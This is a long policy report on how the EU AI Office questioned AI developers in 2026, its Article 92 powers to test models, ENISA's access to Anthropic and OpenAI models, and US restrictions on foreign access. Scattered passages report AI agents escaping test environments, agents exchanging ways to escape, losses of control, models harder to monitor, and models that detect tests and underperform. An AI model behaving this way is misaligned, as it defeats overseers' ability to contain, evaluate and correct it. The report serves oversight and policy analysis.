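Mätzler, who works with the recipients, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August. That fits Virkkunen's statement, in an interview Euractiv published on Wednesday 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests to Borak the same day (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because the press had reported the requests three days earlier.

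Virkkunen described two sets of questions. The safety set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects:

- *Security.* The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. As Constantin reported from a speech Virkkunen gave on 9 October, this included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.
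- *Outside evaluation.* It asked how much access companies give to external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.
- *Monitoring.* It asked how companies watch the use of a model once the public can use it.

The Commission sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies, asking how they comply with EU copyright rules. Accounts differ on how it selected them. According to Mondaq, the companies had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor joined the informal talks. According to Euractiv's report of the interview, a company could receive a request if it had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, so publishing a summary did not rule out a request. Euractiv's version is more reliable because it comes from Virkkunen.

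It is less clear whether the figure of 30 includes the companies that received the safety questions. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, and treated them as a single group. Mätzler writes that providers of general-purpose models received the requests, and that those whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. If so, the two sets of questions may have been a common questionnaire with an extra part for the largest developers, which could explain why Borak described one group.

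The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen said in August that not every provider had received one, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. But in November she said the safety questions had gone to all the main AI companies. Google, Meta and xAI seem to belong in that group, but no official appears to have named them. Regnier stressed that the Commission was only requesting information at this stage and was still talking with companies, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

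### The report that OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed enough

On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to the two companies after judging that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

Although some reports gave the impression of a new round of requests in October, Euronews was most likely reporting who had received the August letters and why. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the AI Office had sent the requests on the advice of the Scientific Panel, which Virkkunen had addressed on 9 October, but she already described the requests in that speech, so the panel's advice at that meeting cannot have prompted them. The subjects she listed in Dublin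 on 14 October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were also the same as in August.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches. Virkkunen later said that the August questions were about the companies' general practices and that specific questions about incidents followed in November, which suggests a looser connection. The incidents may well have prompted the August questions, particularly the one about containment, but the Commission does not seem to have asked for a full account of them in August.

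No named official has confirmed the claim that the earlier documents were insufficient, and The Next Web could not verify the report independently. The claim also doesn't specify what the documents were. They could have been briefing notes about the incidents, or Frameworks or Model Reports, which only the Code requires. If officials found the Model Reports insufficient, the Code's main reporting channel would have a serious problem, but a request for more information would be natural if they had received only short notes about two incidents.

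### The replies and the November questions

On 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that every company had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the replies (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, 2026; ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had therefore replied within 11 weeks. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers, and Virkkunen did not say whether the 30 or so companies in the copyright set had also replied.

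The analysis may take a while. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

Virkkunen also revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents. Officials wanted to know:

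- how many incidents there had been, and which of them had occurred in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI had already admitted this about GPT-6 Astra in its public system card.

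Virkkunen explained the questions by saying that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have a complete picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing. When ECO asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, she said yes. That answer is hard to reconcile with her remark about the press unless she meant that the companies had reported only some incidents, or that the unreported ones did not meet the legal threshold.

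The AI Office sent its November questions only to these two companies. But Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen's October speech also mentioned losses of control over agents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, and she told the Portuguese journalists that other companies had had incidents. The AI Office may have been satisfied with what those companies told it, or it may have started with the most serious cases.

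No answer to the November questions had become public by early December.

### How a request could lead to a penalty

By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, and no finding that either had broken the law. Virkkunen told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information and that it is "also possible" to start investigations, which implies that the Commission had not yet done so. Several news outlets have written that the Commission is "investigating" the two companies, which is true in the everyday sense that officials are collecting facts about them.

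The rules for such proceedings are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can use its powers to request information and test models without opening proceedings. If it wants to impose a fine, it proceeds as follows:

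1. The Commission opens proceedings over a particular breach.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company has at least 21 days to respond in writing. Only at this point can it ask to see the Commission's file.
4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

The Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company that avoided a fine by hiding a fact could therefore face the same case again.

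The Commission can order interim measures without waiting for proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, and an answer to a request for information could supply the evidence.

One provision might discourage companies from volunteering information. A company that voluntarily supplies a document for proceedings agrees that the Commission may give others access to it under the rules on access to the file. If Anthropic volunteered evidence in a case against OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read it in full. They would have to keep it secret, even from OpenAI, but Anthropic might still prefer to share less.

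### What the questions reveal about the first year

The AI Office may ask about a subject even if companies have already told it something about that subject. A formal answer makes the company liable for errors. Identical questions also produce answers that officials can compare across companies, which is difficult with Model Reports because each company uses its own definitions. And some recipients of the safety questions may never have promised a Model Report, as Meta has not.

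The table lists each subject next to the document that should have covered it, with an estimate of how strongly the question suggests a gap in what officials knew.

| Subject of the question | Where officials might already have found the answer | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Signatories' Model Reports | Weak; officials may have wanted comparable answers or answers from non-signatories |
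| Access for outside evaluators | Signatories' Model Reports, and the evaluators themselves | Weak, for the same reasons |
| Monitoring after release | Signatories' Model Reports, in part | Weak, for the same reasons |
| Copyright and training data | Public summaries and informal talks | Strong; the Commission chose recipients because they had not published or replied |
| Number of incidents, and which were in Europe | Incident reports, but only for serious incidents | Strong; Virkkunen said that the picture was incomplete |
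| Models that caused the incidents | Incident reports | Moderate; a proper report names the model, so the gap probably concerns unreported incidents |
| Changes after the incidents | Final incident reports and updated Model Reports | Moderate; some of these may not have been due yet |
| Difficulty of monitoring new models | Model Reports | Weak; officials already knew of the problem from public reports |

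The evidence is strongest for incidents. Most of the known cases happened between April and July 2026, when the Commission relied on informal cooperation. In November, the AI Office was still asking how many there had been. It would not have needed to ask if the companies had given it a full list. This does not show that they broke the law, because the Act does not require them to report near misses or events without serious harm.

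On security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the public record supports only the conclusion that a year of dialogue had not given officials everything they wanted from every major developer in a form they could rely on. If Euronews is right about the voluntary documents, that was also true of OpenAI and Anthropic, although both had signed the whole Code.

Even with formal requests, the AI Office still depends on the companies' answers. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, for example about computing power and test results, and that the EU should be able to verify these. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from testing models to fining companies and removing models from the market.

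The threat of a fine can deter a company from hiding what it knows, but it is less useful if, as Virkkunen suspects, the company does not know what its agents have done. OpenAI could honestly answer the question about the number of incidents and still leave out one that nobody had noticed. The Commission could fine OpenAI for that omission only if it could show that the company had been negligent in not finding the incident.

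## Whether EU officials can test the models themselves

Documents, incident reports and answers to formal questions all come from the company that built the model. An official who tests the model chooses the questions and sees the results directly. The Commission can now demand access to run such tests. However, the only EU body known to have tested the leading American models is the EU's cybersecurity agency, not the AI Office, and its tests followed negotiations with the companies.

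### What a test can show

If a company reports that its model failed a hacking task, officials can ask for details. With access to the model, they could also repeat the test with better tools, more time or a differently worded instruction. They could also run it many times, as a criminal with an account would, and the number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but over 50 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

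Officials could also run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compare the results. They could check things a company may have neglected, such as whether a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English also blocks it in Hungarian.

Testing a model reveals little about its developer's plans or past incidents, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability, whether officials or the developer run it. Martino Lena calls access necessary but not enough, because companies still write many of the definitions that officials enforce. Relying on company definitions is mainly a problem for compliance checks. If officials only want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, they can set their own test and pass mark.

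### What Article 92 allows

The power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation:

- to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if formal requests for information have not produced enough;
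- to investigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel.

Under the first ground, officials must request information before they test a model. The August and November requests could lead to an evaluation if the AI Office finds the answers inadequate. The second ground does not require a prior request, but it covers only models with systemic risk. The panel's alert is the main example of a trigger, but officials could also act on their own initiative. In both cases, they must first consult the AI Board but do not need its approval.

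A request for access takes much the same form as a request for information, but must also include the Commission's reasons for making it. The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue first, this time about the company's internal tests and safeguards. A company that needs more time must explain why before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

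The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out how far the access can go. It must suit the aims of the evaluation, and it can extend to everything that the company's own employees can reach. The regulation mentions several forms:

- *A programming interface.* Officials send the model instructions and receive its answers, much as a business customer does.
- *The weights.* Officials could study the model's internal numbers, or train it further to see which abilities its safety training had hidden.
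- *Source code and hosting infrastructure.* Officials could examine the software and the computers around the model, for example to judge whether an agent could get out of its test environment.
- *The state of the system.* Officials could inspect and change this while they use the model, perhaps to find out whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test.

The company must also remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. A daily limit on requests could be such a constraint, since 100 tasks with 50 attempts each require 5,000 runs. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the same reason.

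The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of what officials do with the model, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a company could read the test questions, it could train its next model to do well on them.

By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### The people who would do the testing

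The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Virkkunen put the number at more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story of 31 July, describes 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. If they were new recruits, the number of people doing this work roughly doubled. But 38 is so close to the other two figures that the story may be describing the existing unit.

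Forty people would have to cover the four risks the Code specifies, about ten for each if the Office divided its staff evenly. They also have to read Model Reports, incident reports and the answers to formal requests. For comparison, METR's testers spent ten business days on one question about Claude Opus 5.5. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including Benifei and Lagodinsky, warned the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

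The AI Office's structure also provides for a lead scientific adviser, who is meant to ensure the scientific quality of its work on models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel of 60 experts, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. The panel's members can raise alerts and carry out evaluations, and the Commission can appoint them directly.

The Commission can also hire outsiders, either by publishing a call for experts and keeping a standing list of those it selects, or by awarding contracts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The Next Web reports that the AI Office had external evaluators before August, and that they too had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models.

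An expert must be independent of AI companies. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether the expert has already evaluated models for the Commission. The company under evaluation may object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if an objection is clearly justified.

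These rules could make recruitment difficult, because the people with the most experience testing unreleased models often gained it by working with the AI companies. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but does not automatically exclude people who have them. The Commission would have few experienced testers if it applied the rules strictly, but a looser approach would invite criticism that the companies' own partners were checking them.

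### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber

In spring 2026 the Commission could not yet use Article 92. Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos Preview in April but considered it too good at finding security flaws for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a selected group of mostly American organisations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The group included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and the security firm CrowdStrike. The only known recipient outside the United States was the British government, whose AI Security Institute had tested the model before its launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

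In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer at a press briefing and named three possible recipients: the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission had not yet chosen between them.

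Regnier said the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but had not got that far. It is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier did not answer directly, and iTnews understood him to mean that the two sides had not yet discussed access.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was offering to let officials inspect the model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, presented the offer in a letter to the Commission and the member states. He wrote of "democratising access to the defensive tools" that trusted organisations could use to protect themselves. An agency that gets a tool to defend its own network can learn a lot about the tool, but it may not get the version without safeguards that a risk assessment would need.

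Anthropic made its own offer in late May, after Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate joining Project Glasswing. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said the two sides were still working out the conditions. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* reported that the Commission described several meetings as productive on 1 June, and that ENISA was the expected recipient. It also reported that the early fears about Mythos now seemed overstated, which EU officials could not check without access.

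### What ENISA received and tested

The talks took all summer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access, made harder by White House limits on foreign access. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

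The Commission confirmed the same day that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to Benin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI had begun releasing the model a week earlier.

| Model | What an EU body is known to have received | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | ENISA had an offer from late May | None confirmed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The Commission had an offer in May | None confirmed |
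| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA had access by 10 September | Under way on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA had access by 10 September | Under way on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access, according to the Commission | None |
| Models from the French company Mistral | ENISA had access by October | Under way in October |
| Chinese open-weight models | ENISA runs them on its own computers | Confirmed in October |

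ENISA has published no results for any of these models. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that the agency kept the EU's cybersecurity threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. The agency was still evaluating the effect of AI and had not yet included it in the rating.

ENISA's purpose also differs from the AI Office's. It helps EU institutions and member states defend themselves, and *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) presents the tests partly as a way for the EU to improve its own security. The agency wants to know how well Mistral's models can find, repair and exploit flaws in computer systems, according to *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (ECO, 2026). If it examines Mythos 5 and Astra in the same way, its results will cover cyberattacks but not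 biological weapons, manipulation or most of what could lead to a loss of control. Neither ENISA nor the Commission has said publicly whether the AI Office receives the results.

The Chinese models are the easiest to study because anyone can download their weights. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, confirmed that the agency tests them on secure internal systems with no internet connection, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*. ENISA can run these tests as often as it likes without any company's permission. It could do the same with an American open-weight model, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, but not with Mythos 5 or Astra, which their developers keep on servers they control.

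### Models that Europeans cannot buy

Even with Article 92 in force, the Commission might not have been able to demand access to Mythos Preview. If a company offers a model only to American customers, the model is not on the EU market and the company does not have to submit a Model Report on it, even if criminals could use it to attack a European hospital. At most, officials might find a hint of the model in the forecast in the company's Framework.

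Mythos Preview may have been placed on the EU market, because supplying a model to a few selected customers can count. Several members of Project Glasswing have large European operations. Anthropic probably owed the AI Office a Model Report if it let one of their European subsidiaries use the model in the course of business, but probably not if the members used it only in the United States. Anthropic has not said publicly where the members used it.

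In late May, Anthropic said it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all its customers within weeks. If that included European customers and a model's training run had crossed the threshold, Anthropic already had to notify the Commission of that model, but it did not have to hand over any test results.

The Commission is in a stronger position with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA has no access to. Anthropic has published the EU's training-data summary for that model, which suggests that the company considers it to be on the EU market. The AI Office could therefore request access to Mythos 5.1 under Article 92, and a refusal could lead to a fine. It is not publicly known whether the office has considered making such a request.

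### Access as a security risk

At the May briefing, Politico asked what would happen if access to such a model ended up in the wrong hands. Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary security precautions. The version most useful to testers lacks the usual safeguards, so a thief who stole an official's login could use it to look for security flaws in hospitals or power grids. The test results would also be valuable to a thief because they might include unrepaired security flaws.

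Giving officials a copy of a model's weights is riskier than letting them use the model through a programming interface, because anyone who steals the copy has the model permanently. With an interface, the weights stay on the company's servers and the company can cut off a stolen account. The AI Office would therefore need a strong reason to ask for weights, and would have to keep them on computers at least as well protected as the company's own.

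If the Commission switches off logging, the company cannot read the officials' questions, but it also loses the usual means of noticing that somebody else is using the officials' account. The regulation allows the Commission to switch off logging only as far as necessary, so the company might keep a record of when and from where officials connect while deleting what they ask. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain their own security procedures, which the Commission has to assess before it appoints them.

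The EU had its own security concern. According to Mediafax, the spring negotiations also covered how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used Mythos. If ENISA searches a government network for flaws with a model on Anthropic's servers, details of that network pass through an American company. An EU agency may therefore want to limit what it shows the model, which would make the test less realistic.

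The Next Web reports that the Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access" as part of its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Standard terms could spare officials and companies long negotiations over each new model, like those held over the summer.

### Hungary's plan for teams inside the laboratories

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, which would give officials much more access to the companies. The experts could take part in a model's development and testing, assess its risks, and slow or stop its development if necessary, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). They would have to pass vetting and hold a security clearance, and national contact points would stand by in case a company lost control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor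 grave*.

The teams would fill the largest gap in Article 92, which is timing. All the incidents of summer 2026 that the companies have acknowledged as break-ins happened during tests. A team inside the laboratory might have noticed, for example, that OpenAI's agents were exchanging ways to escape. The teams would also see models before any customer used them.

The AI Act does not provide for teams of EU officials to be stationed permanently in AI laboratories. Article 92 lets officials evaluate a particular model for stated reasons, and the exemption for research and testing would give companies grounds to object to permanent teams. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but it has no express power to stop a training run in California. EU law could at most make accepting the teams a condition for selling models in Europe, and a company could respond by releasing its models there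 later or not at all.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, wants an international agreement. Before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, he said that the companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to act.

Other governments have been more cautious. At the same meeting, Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, called for Europe to play an important role in creating a framework, and her Estonian colleague Liisa Pakosta said a "global understanding" was needed. In the remarks that Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports, neither minister took up the idea of placing teams in the laboratories. Finland and Estonia had asked in an earlier letter for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, which would require money and staff but not a presence inside the companies.

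### Whether embedded evaluators would report to Brussels

Anthropic has promised something similar to the Hungarian plan. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. In an essay in late November, Amodei called for laws on AI safety and for independent experts in development and testing. Tanács cited the essay to support his own proposal.

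Neither company is known to have said that these evaluators will report to the AI Office. They would not do so automatically, because whom they may tell would depend on their agreement with the company. Under the Hungarian plan, the experts would answer to the EU and could intervene against the company's wishes.

Some of the evaluators' findings could still reach the AI Office through the Model Report, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote those agreements to allow sharing findings with the Office, officials would receive them when the model reached the EU market. Officials could get them earlier if the agreements also let evaluators contact the Office directly, for instance after an agent escaped from a test.

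The AI Office could also formally request the findings. Virkkunen told ECO in November that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use outside evaluators, but Article 55 does not expressly require this. The Code contains a firmer commitment to use them, but it allows exceptions and does not bind Meta.

Embedded evaluators might even make it harder for the Commission to find its own testers. An expert who has spent a year on contract inside Anthropic would know its models better than almost anyone in Brussels. But because of that contract, the Commission would have to question the expert's independence before appointing them to evaluate any company's model under Article 92.

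## American government pressure and its effect on what firms hand over

The US government objected to the Code of Practice before the Commission had finished it, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two of its models. Such pressure could leave the AI Office with less information in four ways. Companies could refuse to sign the Code or withdraw from it. They could cut passages from their reports on national-security grounds. Washington could stop models or test results from going abroad. The Commission could ask for less, or enforce the rules later, to avoid a trade dispute. Of these, only the restriction on models has clearly hindered an EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA.

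### The objections to the Code in 2025

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the latest draft of the Code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 25 April 2025). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

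Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes the letter as a demand to withdraw the Code, which it called "excessively burdensome". The other two accounts are narrower and suggest that Washington might have accepted a less burdensome version.

The Commission kept the Code but published it about ten weeks after the planned date of 2 May. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that the delay came from requests to extend the consultations, and did not mention the American letter.

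On 30 July 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Brussels of forcing companies to sign the Code. Speaking at the think tank CSIS in Washington, he said the Europeans had American companies "over the barrel of a gun" (transcript, CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He argued that a company that did not sign would instead face the much more stringent and still undefined AI Act.

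Kratsios was right that companies had strong reasons to sign. They want access to a large market, and the Commission had promised signatories more predictable treatment. But a company that refuses the Code is subject to the same law and faces closer questioning under it. Meta had already refused when he spoke, and xAI signed one of the Code's three chapters the next day. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a former EU policymaker also strongly rebutted his remarks.

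### Washington's reasons

Kratsios made the administration's case at the same event, saying that the Europeans had started on their law before today's language models existed and still sorted AI into "antiquated" categories of high and low risk. He also objected to a single set of rules for every use of AI. He said the American drug regulator should judge AI in medical diagnosis and the transport regulator should judge self-driving cars, because they already know those industries.

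This criticism fits the Act's rules for high-risk systems much better than its rules for general-purpose models. A model that can write software, discuss virology and operate a web browser doesn't belong to a single industry, and a drug regulator would not normally examine whether the model can hack into a power company.

Kratsios called it critically important for federal experts, for example at the national laboratories, to evaluate whether models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. He complained that the Biden administration had let these risks dominate its whole AI policy. So the American position in 2025 was that governments could know something about dangerous abilities, but European officials should not set general rules for American companies.

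*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the American think tank ITIF, argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter investment and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. Nagrath does not speak for the government, but the administration shares her concern about China. She says the Act burdens American companies disproportionately, but also notes that it applies to providers worldwide and that American firms are the leading suppliers. Much of the imbalance she describes therefore follows from their success in Europe.

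The Commission usually answers that the law applies to everyone who does business in the EU. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, said in 2025 that all companies operating there must follow EU laws and respect European values. Liberal.gr's *Πρέσβης των ΗΠΑ στην ΕΕ* quotes the remark alongside American criticism of technology fines.

### The separate dispute over online platforms

Most of Washington's public threats concerned other laws. The Digital Markets Act limits the power of large technology companies over their competitors, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. The White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion", according to Digital Watch's *White House condemns EU fines on Apple and Meta*.

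According to a Financial Times report relayed by TRT World, the US sought possible concessions on the Digital Services Act during trade talks that August, which the Commission called a red line. The framework trade deal left the EU's technology laws unchanged. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Remain a Flash Point in US Trade Talks* (2025) reported that within days, on 25 August, the White House threatened additional tariffs over those laws.

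The Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called this an attack on all American technology platforms and the American people. That month, the State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, linked this dispute to AI. He told CNBC that Europe would need American data centres, data and AI hardware to take part in the AI economy, and could not have them while over-regulating the companies and imposing huge fines. He was talking about technology companies in general, but the same argument would apply to a fine under the AI Act.

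| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission | The Code |
| April 2025 | White House attack on the Apple and Meta fines | Platform rules |
| July 2025 | Kratsios's remarks at CSIS | The Code and the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Threat of additional tariffs | EU technology laws, mainly platform rules |
| December 2025 | Rubio's attack on the X fine; entry ban on Breton | Platform rules |
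| March 2026 | Puzder's warning | Regulation and fines for technology companies |
| June 2026 | Order to Anthropic | Foreign use of two American models |

The French think tank Ifri (2026) found in April that American pressure had intensified. Washington had previously complained of protectionism and discrimination, and now also accused the EU of censorship and of lacking democratic legitimacy. The censorship charge has little bearing on the AI Office's work, because a confidential report on whether a model can help build a weapon does not limit what anybody may say online. The tariff threats could matter more, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which might avoid disputes with American companies under any law if it fears new tariffs.

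### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

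The department cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, the version for the general public. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the method revealed only minor, known flaws and that competitors' public models could be made to do much the same.

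The order came three days after Anthropic released the models, while the company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the Commerce Department wanted to keep information from EU regulators. European officials lost access because they were foreign, like everyone else outside the United States.

The Commission responded cautiously. Regnier said on 14 June that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns that needed addressing, but that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, was blunter the next day, saying Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

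Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was friendlier at the G7 summit on 17 June. She praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and compared this to testing aircraft before they take off. tportal's *U zajedničkom je interesu SAD-a i EU-a korištenje najboljih AI modela* reports that she looked forward to working with the United States on it. The Commission therefore wanted Europeans to count as trusted partners and was not defending unrestricted access.

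Washington relaxed the ban in stages. By 27 June it had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported. By 1 July it had lifted the ban altogether, after at most 19 days. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), Anthropic accepted three conditions:

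- to look for security risks in its most advanced models and deal with them;
- to coordinate safety protocols, standards and release procedures with the US government, for current and future models;
- to report any malicious activity it identified to federal officials immediately.

Much less is known about the limits on OpenAI. The Czech site natoaktual.cz, in an article based on Washington Post reporting, wrote in July that the Trump administration had temporarily restricted both companies to keep American adversaries from misusing their technology. It did not say which OpenAI models were affected, or for how long.

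### Whether the limits kept EU officials from the models

ENISA was negotiating for access to Mythos when the order arrived, but accounts differ on how far the talks had got. *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (PYMNTS, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of 25 June, says that Anthropic had given the agency access at the start of June. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) likewise says that ENISA was "cut off". If so, ENISA may already have been testing the model when the order ended its access.

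In June, ENISA most likely lost the prospect of access rather than a working account, although it could have had a few days of use between 1 and 12 June. On 1 June, the Commission's Regnier welcomed only "potential future access", according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), and the two sides had not yet agreed on terms. Bloomberg's September report also describes an offer in late May, not access.

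The order did not affect all early users equally. Constantin reports that Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations the earlier Mythos Preview, and that some of them, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept it throughout. He explains that access followed the export rule, so an EU agency would have been denied access even if it had signed its agreement in April.

It is harder to say how much of the delay Washington caused. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June and announced access on 10 September, 101 days later. The ban covered at most 19 of those days. However, Bloomberg's September report, carried by Business Standard, states that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the White House had eased its restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with IO+, which wrote that both models were available in Europe again by 1 July.

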